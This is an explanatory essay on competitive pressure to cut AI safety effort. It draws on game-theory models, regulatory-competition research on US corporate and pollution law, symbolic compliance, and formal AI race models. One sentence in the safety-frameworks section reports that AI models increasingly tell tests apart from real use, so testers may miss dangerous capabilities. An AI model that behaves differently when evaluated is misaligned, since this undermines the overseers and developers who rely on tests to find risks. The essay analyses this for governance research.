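# Race-to-the-bottom dynamics in AI safety: competition, hidden effort and the threat of regulation

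## How competition can lower safety when nobody is watching

In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers a standard because its rivals do or might, until all of them are worse off than if they had all kept it. The standard can be a wage, a tax rate, a pollution limit or the care a company takes before it releases a product. In artificial intelligence, the worry is that developers will take less care. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Before releasing a model, they can test it for dangerous abilities, secure it against misuse, and hold it back if the results are bad. All of this costs money, and much of it takes time. A developer that skips some of it may reach the market sooner, which gives its rivals a reason to skip some too.

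People disagree about how much competition leads AI developers to cut back on safety. Drug makers also gain from being first, but they generally still test their drugs. Much seems to depend on whether outsiders can tell a careful company from a careless one, and whether anyone can penalize the careless one.

### Companies race, and so do governments

"Race to the bottom" can mean that companies cut their own safety work or that governments loosen the rules companies must follow. Writers on AI often don't separate the two. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines race dynamics to include both AI developers and "state-like actors" that hurry to gain an advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

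In regulatory competition, governments change their rules to attract or keep mobile businesses, which can push standards up as well as down. In AI, fear of a foreign rival can have a similar effect even if no company threatens to move, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) accuses technology companies of playing up that fear to keep regulators away. When a government drops a rule, a company that cuts corners has less to lose, so a race between governments can start or worsen one between companies.

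### The prisoner's dilemma with numbers

Game theorists have a standard model of the companies' problem, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game 100 times in a row in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain the game to psychologists.

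In this game, two AI developers each choose between careful and rushed development. The numbers are invented and stand for whatever a company values, such as profit, reputation or influence over the technology.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | Company 6, rival 6 | Company 1, rival 8 |
| **Company rushes** | Company 8, rival 1 | Company 3, rival 3 |

If the rival is careful, the company gets 6 by being careful and 8 by rushing. If the rival rushes, the company gets 1 by being careful and 3 by rushing. Rushing gains the company 2 in both cases. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both were careful.

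Trust between the companies would not fix this, because a company does better by rushing even when it is certain that its rival will take care. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a general version of the table, with letters for the payoffs and a probability *p* that the other company cooperates. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. With the numbers above, the expected payoff is 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) for taking care and 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) for rushing, so rushing is better by 2 for every value of *p*.

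Trust starts to matter when the payoffs change. Suppose customers avoid a product they know to be unsafe, so a company that rushes while its rival is careful gets 5 instead of 8. A company now does best to be careful if its rival is, and it should be careful if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. This kind of game is called a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues consider it easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma, and much of their advice amounts to turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by raising the value of mutual care, lowering the reward for exploiting a careful rival, and giving companies grounds to believe each other.

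A penalty, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a lost customer, can also change the payoffs. Rushing gains 2, so a penalty deters it only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds 2. A penalty of 10 is enough if the chance of detection is above 20%. If the chance is 5%, the penalty has to exceed 40.

Bigger penalties can make up for poor detection only up to a point, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a 5% chance of detection means that only a fine of 40 would make a company careful, no fine will work on a company worth 30. Askell and colleagues raise this problem about catastrophic accidents in particular, since a company may give too little weight to harms far larger than what it can lose.

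### What slow detection does to cooperation

Real developers compete repeatedly, which ought to discourage cheating on safety, because a company that cheats this year may find that its rivals no longer hold back next year. Suppose that two companies start out careful, that each will rush for ever once it discovers that the other has rushed, and that discovery takes *k* rounds. A company that falls behind cannot infer cheating from its own results alone, because its rival may have skipped tests or hired better engineers.

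The cheat gains 2 in each of the *k* rounds before discovery. After that both companies rush, and it gets 3 a round where it would have had 6, a loss of 3 in every later round. How these compare depends on the discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one point in the next round. It is low for an impatient company, and also for a company that expects the race to end soon. Added up over all rounds, the gain from cheating is 2(1 − *δ*ᵏ)/(1 − *δ*) and the loss is 3*δ*ᵏ/(1 − *δ*). Care holds if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to:

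*δ*ᵏ ≥ 0.4

If a rival discovers cheating after one round, a discount factor of 0.4 is enough, so even a rather short-sighted company will stay careful. The factor must be about 0.80 if discovery takes four rounds, and about 0.93 if it takes twelve. For the same penalty, a company with a factor of 0.7 stays careful if its rival needs two rounds to catch it and cheats if the rival needs three.

People do seem to respond to each other in roughly this way. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) based their choices partly on what their opponent had done before. But cooperation is harder to sustain in reality than in the repeated game. Askell and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, and that a company can break one unintentionally because it didn't foresee the effects of a small safety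 budget. A rival that retaliates at every suspicion will then start races by mistake. They also note that very fast progress makes the game more like a single round, since a company that gets far enough ahead doesn't need to fear what the others do next.

In this game, the only way a company can punish a rival for rushing is to rush as well, so the public gets two careless developers instead of one. A regulator that can fine the cheat can punish it without making another developer careless.

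### Safety effort is harder to see than capability

Observability is how well and how soon outsiders can see what a company does, and for AI developers it depends on the activity. Anyone with access to a released model can measure its capabilities. Outsiders mostly can't see the safety effort behind it, including how long the testers had, what they found, and whether a manager overruled them. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, is partly observable. Outsiders notice if releases slow down, but they can't easily tell whether a company has also slowed its work on unreleased models.

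So a company can also rush while appearing careful, an option that the table leaves out. Suppose the penalty is 10 and the chance of detection is 30%. Rushing openly gains 2 but costs 3 in expected penalties, so it is unprofitable. Now suppose the company spends 0.5 on a published policy and a small safety team. This reassures outsiders, who look less closely, and the chance of detection falls to 10%. Rushing still gains 2 but now costs only 1.5 (1 in expected penalties plus the 0.5 spent on appearing careful), so it is profitable.

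This is called symbolic compliance, which means adopting the outward form of a rule or promise (a policy, a team, a report) without the conduct it is supposed to bring. The idea comes from sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) tried to explain why so many organisations have elaborate formal structures that do little to steer the work. They argued that organisations adopt the offices, programmes and procedures society expects because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not it improves the work. These structures often get in the way of the work, so organisations let the work depart from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Hospitals, for example, count patients treated and try to ignore cure rates. Organisations also turn inspection into a ceremony, because a real inspection would show the gap between the formal structure and the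 work.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where output is "difficult to appraise", as in research and development units. If customers can easily judge a product, they will judge it rather than the organisation's official structure. Meyer and Rowan did not think decoupling was necessarily fraudulent. Staff who believe in the official structure may work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies often prefer not to look. Their theory offers propositions to test, but they did not measure how often decoupling happens.

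Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act, which made discrimination illegal without defining it clearly. Employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, and many created new offices and grievance procedures. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast's summary of her articles from 1992 and 1999, lists three features of law that give organisations this much discretion: ambiguous terms, requirements about procedure, and weak enforcement. Courts could then come to treat a grievance procedure as evidence of reasonable effort even if it did little to reduce discrimination, though some judges still held the employer liable. A reviewer who applied Edelman's *Working Law* to financial regulation named the lack of clear outcome measures as another cause.

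In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec describes how American environmental, securities and health care law, among other fields, reduces a company's liability if it can show an "effective" internal compliance structure. She found little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct. If she is right, a company can lower its expected penalty by building the structure without changing its conduct.

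For AI developers, the most visible structure is the safety framework, a published policy that says which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, though most of this risk management was still voluntary. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviewers on the ground that it often remains unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. This makes the job harder for even a diligent reviewer.

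None of this shows that the frameworks are empty. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes, following Meyer and Rowan, that regulatory pressure on AI produces more committees and frameworks without a matching increase in control over decisions, but this has not been established as a finding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a company with few public commitments may have stronger internal governance than one with many, so the length of a company's framework is poor evidence of how careful the company is.

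### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

Askell and colleagues consider the objection that races to the bottom should be everywhere if companies benefit from speed and safety is hard to see. They use the pharmaceutical industry as an example. They think the most plausible explanation for why such races aren't everywhere is that regulation, self-regulation (rules an industry sets and polices for itself), liability and market forces make companies in established industries bear much of the cost of their own safety failures. Together these raise the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. Drug makers still compete hard on speed, but they cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed the evidence from its trials, which largely removes the option of skipping them.

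Each of these forces looked weaker for AI in 2019. Buyers could not judge how safe a complex model was, so they could not pay more for a safer one. The developers might not know either. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product, such as a defendant whom a court's software scores unfairly, and some harms would be too spread out to blame on any one company. Few regulations targeted AI, and Askell and colleagues feared that companies would relocate to avoid national rules. They concluded that competition could lead companies to invest less in safety than those companies would like.

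That conclusion rests on assumptions they state openly. The argument holds only if coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better by copying the leader and learning from its mistakes. If that holds for AI, the 2 that a company gains by rushing shrinks or disappears. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they do not believe and which makes the conclusion more pessimistic than it need be. Finally, they acknowledge that drug makers may be careful for some unidentified reason that could also apply to AI developers.

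Competition does not always lead to a race to the bottom, and four questions help to tell when one is likely. The first is what a company gains by cutting safety. A lead of a few weeks may not be worth much in a market where buyers switch easily. The second is who bears the harm. An airline that crashes its own planes loses customers, while a factory that pollutes a river downstream may lose none. The third is who can see that safety has been cut, and whether they see it before the product is out or only after an accident. The fourth is who can punish it. An industry body may be able to expel a member, but a member that loses nothing by leaving has little reason to fear expulsion. It may have more to fear if the industry works in a regulatory shadow, which is the influence that a public authority has on self-regulation when it can inspect, punish or impose binding rules of its own.

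## When governments compete by lowering standards: company charters and pollution rules

Lawyers and economists have argued about races between governments for more than a century, and they have far more evidence about them than anyone has about races between AI developers. Much of the argument is about how American states can offer businesses company law that suits their managers and pollution rules that are cheap to meet.

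An American company can register in any state, wherever its offices and factories are. That state's law governs what the managers owe the shareholders, and the state earns revenue from the registration, or charter. New Jersey and Delaware dropped many of their restrictions on companies to win this business. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) traces complaints about this competition back to 1904. In 1933 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis called it a race "not of diligence but of laxity".

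### Cary and Winter on Delaware

William Cary made the complaint famous in 1974 with his article *Federalism and Corporate Law*. Managers have a large say in where a company registers, and Delaware relied on the revenue from charters. Cary argued that Delaware therefore wrote its law to please managers, often at shareholders' expense. According to *Federalism and Takeover Law* (2001), his examples included weak fiduciary duties (managers' legal duties to act in shareholders' interest) and rules on how a parent company may treat a subsidiary. He feared that competition forced other states to offer similar rules, and he wanted a federal minimum standard.

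Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that if a state lets managers enrich themselves, investors will pay less for shares in the companies that register there. Those companies will find it harder to raise money, and their low share prices will attract buyers who can take them over and replace the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to register where the law protects shareholders, which encourages states that want charters to offer such law.

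Swire points out that Cary and Winter agreed that competition made company law laxer but disagreed about whether that was bad. Swire suggests separating the question of whether competition makes rules laxer or stricter from the question of whether the result is desirable. A race to the bottom requires both laxer rules and a worse result. This distinction also matters for AI, because a developer may drop a safety test that never found anything, which would loosen its standards without necessarily making its AI less safe.

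Some later evidence favours Winter. Eldar and Magnolfi (2020), in *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, studied where companies chose to register between 1995 and 2013. Most companies disliked laws that protect managers, such as obstacles to takeovers and limits on officers' liability. Eldar and Magnolfi estimate that Delaware would lose a significant share of its market and revenue if it adopted such laws. Small companies have different preferences, which explain why Nevada has gained market share. So a state with lax laws can still attract companies, but on these estimates it doesn't push Delaware to lower its own standards.

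Delaware has always competed under federal supervision, because Congress can override state company law. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that this possible federal "veto" makes it impossible to settle the debate between Cary and Winter. Delaware's law may be good because investors insist on it, or because the state's lawmakers fear that Congress will intervene. Similarly, when a company behaves well under the threat of regulation, its behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do without that threat.

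### Revesz and Swire on pollution

Competition between governments is harder to defend for pollution rules than for company charters, because people who live near a factory can't escape its smoke as easily as shareholders who dislike Delaware's law can sell their shares.

From 1970 the United States adopted federal standards for pollution, including standards for air, water and toxic chemicals. One justification was that states left to themselves would lower their standards to attract industry. Richard Revesz attacked this justification in 1992, after first setting it out as a prisoner's dilemma between states. In Swire's version, two identical states start with the pollution standard that is best for their residents, say 7 on a scale of 10. One lowers its standard to win factories from the other, the other lowers its own to win them back, and both end up at 4. They have the same number of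 factories and the same wages as before, but dirtier air. A federal minimum of 7 would make both better off.

Revesz objected that no formal model showed states falling into this trap. He relied on a 1988 model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which each state sets a pollution standard and a tax on capital. Looser rules attract capital, which raises wages, but they also make the air dirtier. A state loosens its rules until its residents would no longer consider a little more pollution worth the extra wages. Revesz concluded that competition would make standards laxer and that this would be efficient, because some people prefer the higher wages.

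Swire replies that Oates and Schwab's model leaves out what could go wrong. The states in it never respond to each other's decisions, so a prisoner's dilemma can't arise. Its officials also never make mistakes. To decide how far to loosen a rule, real officials have to guess how many factories the change will attract, how much wages will rise, how much dirtier the air will get, and how much their residents will mind.

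The model also assumes that all pollution stays in the state that causes it. But some of it drifts across the border, and some harms people who are not born yet, so a state can gain the wages while others bear the damage. Legal Planet's *The Sting in the Tail of the Clean Air Act* (2026) describes how this may happen after President Trump exempted coal-fired power plants from pollution limits. States whose air gets worse may have to impose much tighter limits on other polluters to meet federal air standards, and they may demand cuts from the states upwind. Without a federal air quality standard to support those demands, they would have to rely largely on persuasion.

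Swire mainly questions the assumption that officials do what their citizens want. A factory owner facing a large bill for pollution control has a strong reason to lobby against it, while each person who breathes the air has much less at stake and probably won't lobby. Officials hear mostly from industry and lean towards it, so standards can end up too low even if no state is responding to another. Swire supports this with the opposite case, in which residents block a new plant nearby even though its total benefits exceed its costs. The rules end up too strict because each neighbour has a lot at stake.

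Swire's objections refute the claim that competition between states is generally efficient. They do not show that federal standards work better, since Congress also faces lobbying and measurement problems, and Swire leaves that comparison to others.

### How often governments really race

Both sides of these disputes mostly assumed that states compete. In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance, and banking and finance to see whether they do. For a race to occur, they say, firms must move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments must set their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances.

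Much more often, each state or country's internal politics produces a different mix of rules, and the differences last. Carruthers and Lamoreaux compare the result to Tiebout sorting, the economist Charles Tiebout's idea that people settle in the places whose taxes and services suit them. When rules do become more alike, it is usually because governments agreed to harmonise them or copied each other.

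A good deal of evidence suggests that firms rarely move because of regulation. Radaelli's 2004 review, *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, quotes the economist Levinson's conclusion that environmental rules make no significant difference to where companies invest, across many industries and periods. Companies care more about wages, access to customers, nearby industry, and whether local people will oppose a new plant. A multinational may also find it cheaper to run all its plants to the strictest standard it faces than to run each one differently. German and American companies have used the same environmental standards in developing countries as at home.

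Firms do move when moving is easy. In the 1860s, when Congress put a 10% tax on notes issued by state-chartered banks, banks switched to federal charters. *Laws of Attraction* (Rao, Yue and Ingram, 2011) examined Walmart's plans for new stores in 3,179 places within 25 miles of a border between a state with a "right-to-work" law and a state without one. These laws let employees of unionised companies refuse to join the union or pay its dues. Walmart was more likely to propose a store on the right-to-work side, and more likely to open it despite protests.

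Rao and colleagues think Walmart took a right-to-work law as a sign that a state was friendly to business in general. They say unions were not the reason for its choice, because it had faced few attempts to unionise it. In 2005, about 23% of right-to-work states had some local limit on the size of stores, compared with about 56% of the others. Walmart could also serve many of the same customers from either side of a state border, so it gave up little by choosing the friendlier state, whereas a steelworks would give up more. The study shows where Walmart went, but not that any state passed its law to attract Walmart, which a race to the bottom would also require.

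A firm has to understand different countries' rules before it can choose between them. Radaelli gives the example of two countries with different tax rates. If they also define taxable income differently and enforce their rules differently, a company can't tell from the rates alone where it will pay less. Competition may therefore be strongest between countries whose systems are already similar.

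Holzinger and Sommerer's *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* tested the race-to-the-bottom theory on the environmental rules of 24 countries from 1970 to 2005. It found that standards rose, and that governments looked for international agreements when competition was imminent. Radaelli reports similar findings from elsewhere. A study of insurance and road haulage in France and Germany found hardly any competition to lower standards, even though companies can often sell across the European Union's single market under their home country's rules, which ought to encourage countries to undercut each other. IPSP's *Governing Capital, Labor and Nature in a Changing World* suggests that changes in labour regulation may owe more to each state's own choices than to pressure from abroad.

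The evidence is mixed. Engel, a law professor, argued that the efficiency argument had little empirical basis and surveyed state environmental regulators to gather evidence. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, by Konisky, also used a survey and found that state regulators are sensitive to how their decisions affect industry. The survey measured attitudes, though, and a regulator who worries about losing a factory may not weaken a rule to keep it. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods, 2021) looked at what states did. Many have passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires, and Woods found that economic competition between states drives the spread of these laws.

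This is probably the best evidence here for a race to the bottom, although the race stops at the federal standard. A state that passes such a law gives up the option of being stricter than the federal minimum, but its standards don't fall below that minimum. So Woods's result is consistent with the old case for federal standards, which is that states lower their standards to compete and a national rule limits how far they go.

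Governments may also loosen rules because they fear companies will leave, even if hardly any would have. In the model from *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres*, only the bank knows how easily it can move abroad, so the government can't be sure whether a threat to leave is a bluff. Surveys of where companies build their plants won't show this effect, because a company whose bluff succeeds stays where it was.

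### Standards can also rise or meet in the middle

David Vogel argued in 1995 that competition can raise standards, and called this the California effect. His main example is car exhaust. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country. Carmakers met the limits because they wanted to sell in such a large market. This showed that the limits were affordable, and carmakers that already met them had less reason to oppose them elsewhere. In 1990 Congress raised the national standard to California's level and let California go further. Twelve eastern states and the District of Columbia said in 1994 that they would follow California.

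Producers sometimes welcome strict rules because their rivals will find them harder to meet. Their support helps standards rise, but it also means a strict rule may exist to protect local firms from competition. Vogel took no position on whether the stricter standards were generally better.

Swire thinks the California effect covers only a small part of environmental law. California can ban polluting cars, but it can't easily ban a clean car made in a polluting factory in Nevada. It would have to inspect a factory in another state, and American courts and international trade rules make it hard to ban goods on the basis of how they were made. Even for products, the effect weakens if buyers can shop across the border. Radaelli nevertheless judged in 2004 that the evidence fitted Vogel's account better than a race to the bottom, though he warned against treating either as a general prediction.

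Magnuson (2020), in *The Race to the Middle*, argues that both camps are wrong to assume that states want to stand out. A state that copies a common law can learn from other states' experience. Companies like rules they already know, and rules that fit together across borders are more useful to everyone who works with them. A state with typical laws is also less likely to provoke Congress into stepping in. Magnuson thinks the result is mediocre but satisfactory law. The drawback is that a bad rule can displace a better one if it is more widespread, and states stop experimenting.

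### From states to AI developers

AI developers compete for customers, staff and capital much as governments compete for mobile firms. Skipping tests to release a model sooner helps a developer compete only if customers switch to it because it was sooner, or engineers and investors prefer it because it is ahead. How readily they do so will vary. Someone who chats with an AI model for an hour a week can change to another as easily as a bank changed its charter. A company that has built its software around one model is more like the owner of a steelworks, who can't easily move it. If most of the money comes from such companies, a lead of a few weeks may attract little business.

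Radaelli's point about information applies here too. Safety effort is much harder to see than capability or price, so customers who switch models will mostly choose one that is better or cheaper. Winter's argument is hard to transfer to AI because investors could read Delaware's statutes and would lose money if the statutes were bad, whereas an AI customer usually can't see a developer's safety work and may not be the one who is harmed. In that respect, AI safety looks more like air pollution than company law.

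The other condition is that a government sets its rules to attract firms. The equivalent in AI is a developer trading safety for speed to win or keep customers, staff or capital. A shorter test does not prove this, because the developer may have run out of money, decided that the test was useless, or misjudged the danger. If two developers cut the same test in the same month, they may be racing, but one may also have copied the other, as governments often do when they are not racing. Stronger evidence would be cuts that spread mainly between developers competing for the same customers, which is close to the pattern Woods found among states.

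Developers' standards could also rise or converge. A big buyer, or a government with a large market, can refuse models that fail a test, and developers may then build every model to pass it. But Swire's limit on the California effect would still apply, because a buyer can test a finished model much more easily than it can check how the developer guards its unreleased models. And if Magnuson is right about states, developers may copy each other's safety policies because a familiar policy reassures customers and discourages legislators from intervening. The similarity would then be weak evidence that any of the policies is good.

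AI companies differ from governments in how they can lower a standard. A legislature that wants to weaken a pollution law has to debate a bill in public, where opponents can organise against it, though governments can also act more quietly, such as by inspecting factories less often. A manager at an AI company can shorten a test in an afternoon, and outsiders may never hear of it. Radaelli attributes the failure of simple race models partly to the slowness of governments, and companies are not slow in the same way. Carruthers and Lamoreaux's finding that governments rarely race is therefore only weak evidence that companies don't.

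AI developers also have no voters to answer to. In Oates and Schwab's model, a state stops loosening its rules when its residents would lose more than they gain. Real states fall short of this, but their residents breathe the air and can vote against the governor. An AI developer that cares only about profit stops cutting safety when further cuts would cost the company more than they bring in. Customers can leave if they find out about the cuts, but other people don't have that option, so the company ignores their losses unless the law makes it pay for harming them.

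In some ways, company owners have more reason to be careful than state governments do. A governor who lets in a polluting factory seldom faces consequences for the damage, while a company can lose its customers or go bankrupt after one bad accident if people can trace the accident back to it.

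## Models and an experiment on a race between two developers

Swire faulted Oates and Schwab for a model in which states never respond to each other. Researchers who model AI races are mostly interested in how developers respond to each other. They rely on models largely because, as *To regulate or not* (2019) argues, there is not yet enough data to study the race directly. Some of their results conflict, usually because the developers in one model can see or do something that those in another cannot.

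### Knowing a rival's strength can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; a version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

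A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

How much safety the teams give up depends on what they know. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it is now more likely by *ε* to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance:

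*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety the most, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-best team. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by dropping its own safety to just under 0.2. The second team would then have only a 20% chance of success, but it would take that chance because it gets nothing if the leader succeeds. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, where the second team could not get ahead even with no precautions.

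The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. In the bottom row, where the teams dislike each other less and cutting safety matters more than talent, it is safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because a larger field then makes it less likely that a weak, careless team will win.

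Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. They also consider encouraging teams to keep their capabilities secret in some situations, but warn that secrecy can hinder trust.

The result depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. A team that learns its rival is close can use this only to decide how much safety to give up, because there is no later round in which to reward or punish anyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster affects all teams equally. A reckless winner therefore can't leave the damage to others, which may make teams more careful in the model than in reality.

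### Two firms that can speed up and slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would pace AI development without government intervention, as several company leaders proposed in September 2026. Each firm picks a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate *g* below 1. If either firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. Otherwise, there is no risk of disaster. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at rate *β*.

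The hazard is the rate at which disaster occurs while the leading firm is above the threshold. It can rise as the leader pulls further ahead, but a constant hazard is easier to work with. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the firms have about a 41% chance of avoiding disaster for one unit of time.

Whether the firms race depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. In an example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate *r* of 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At that discount rate, a payment one time unit away is worth about 5% of the same payment today. An equilibrium here is a pair of plans that neither firm could improve on by changing only its own.

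- **Hazard below 0.5.** Racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two level firms pacing along the threshold for ever. If both race, their profits grow faster by 0.5 than if both pace, which is worth more to them than the hazard costs.
- **Hazard from 0.5 to 1.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Hazard above 1.** Pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not. A leading firm that slows to the pace of the threshold gives up 1 in profit growth, which is less than the hazard it avoids, so it gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

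The middle case resembles the stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.9, each firm gets 0.4 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, in units of its current profit. But a firm can't get the 0.4 by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down while its rival races, and 0.345 if it races too.

The firms in this model hold back only because a disaster would ruin them. Suppose half of all disasters hurt the public but leave the firms in business. The firms then treat a hazard of 0.9 as only 0.45, which is below the lower cutoff, so they race even though the hazard to the public is still 0.9.

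### How long a firm can hide its progress

So far each firm can see how capable the other is. To allow for unreleased models, Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed lag *L*, until it releases the model. Both firms start by pacing along the threshold, and each will race for ever once it finds that the other has sped up.

If both developers keep pacing, their profits grow at a rate of (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5. At a discount rate of 3, those profits are worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 to each.

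A firm that secretly races does better at first. Its capability grows at 1 and its rival's at only 0.5, so its profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. After allowing for the discount rate and a hazard of *λ*, its expected profit shrinks at a rate of 1.5 + *λ*. Once the rival finds out and races too, profit grows at only 1 and expected profit shrinks at 2 + *λ*. Adding up the two periods gives the value of cheating:

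*B*(*L*) = 1/(1.5 + *λ*) − e^(−(1.5 + *λ*)*L*) × [1/(1.5 + *λ*) − 1/(2 + *λ*)]

The longest lag at which pacing survives, *L*\*, satisfies *B*(*L*\*) = 0.4. At a hazard of 0.9, *L*\* is ln(0.0718/0.0167)/2.4, or about 0.61.

| Hazard | Value of pacing | Value of cheating if the rival finds out at once | Value of cheating if the rival never finds out | Longest lag *L*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.7** | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
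| **0.8** | 0.400 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| **0.9** | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |

At a hazard of 1, even cheating that the rival never discovers is worth only 1/2.5 = 0.4, so pacing can last however long detection takes. If the hazard is below 0.5, even a very short detection lag is enough to end pacing. Observability therefore matters most at intermediate risk, and the less dangerous the technology looks to the firms, the sooner they must be able to detect each other's cheating.

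Slow detection also made cheating worthwhile in the repeated game between a careful and a rushed company, but the cheat lost its advantage once it was discovered. Here the cheat has built up a lead of 0.5*L* and keeps it when its rival starts racing.

These time units aren't months or years, and the numbers show only how the longest lag changes with the hazard. A short lag also doesn't guarantee pacing, because two firms that expect each other to race will still race, however quickly they can see each other's progress.

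Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their progress before release. They suggest placing an evaluator inside the company, such as someone from METR, which tests AI models. Faster safety research would also help. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and at every hazard in the table pacing could survive a lag of any length.

For simplicity, they assume that a hidden model brings in no profit and causes no harm until the firm releases it. This may understate the danger of secrecy. If unreleased models can also cause accidents, a long lag puts the public at risk as well as making cheating easier.

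### Seeing capability is not the same as seeing safety effort

Information has different effects in the two models because the developers use it differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a team learns how strong its rival is before making its only decision, and it cuts safety if the rival is close. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, a firm learns when its rival has sped up and can speed up in response. Both firms know this in advance, which gives them a reason to stay slow. So a developer may become more reckless when it learns how strong its rivals are, but more careful when it knows they can see what it is doing.

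The information in both models is only about capability, which may not be enough. Under Armstrong and colleagues' scoring, a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety of 0.9 scores 0.3, as does a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety of 0.3. An outsider who saw only how far each team had got could not tell them apart, but the first team's AI would cause a disaster 10% of the time and the second's 70%.

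Fudenberg and Koh do not model safety effort. Their firms choose only a speed, and the threshold rises at the same rate whatever they do, so an evaluator who measures unreleased models can see everything that matters. Real developers do some of the safety research themselves, so a company could keep to an agreed speed and quietly shrink its safety team. Suppose companies did this and *g* fell from 0.5 to 0.2. The cutoffs would rise to 0.8 and 1.6, and firms facing a hazard of 0.7, which could pace before, would always race. A pacing agreement policed only by capability tests could therefore fail even if nobody exceeded the agreed speed.

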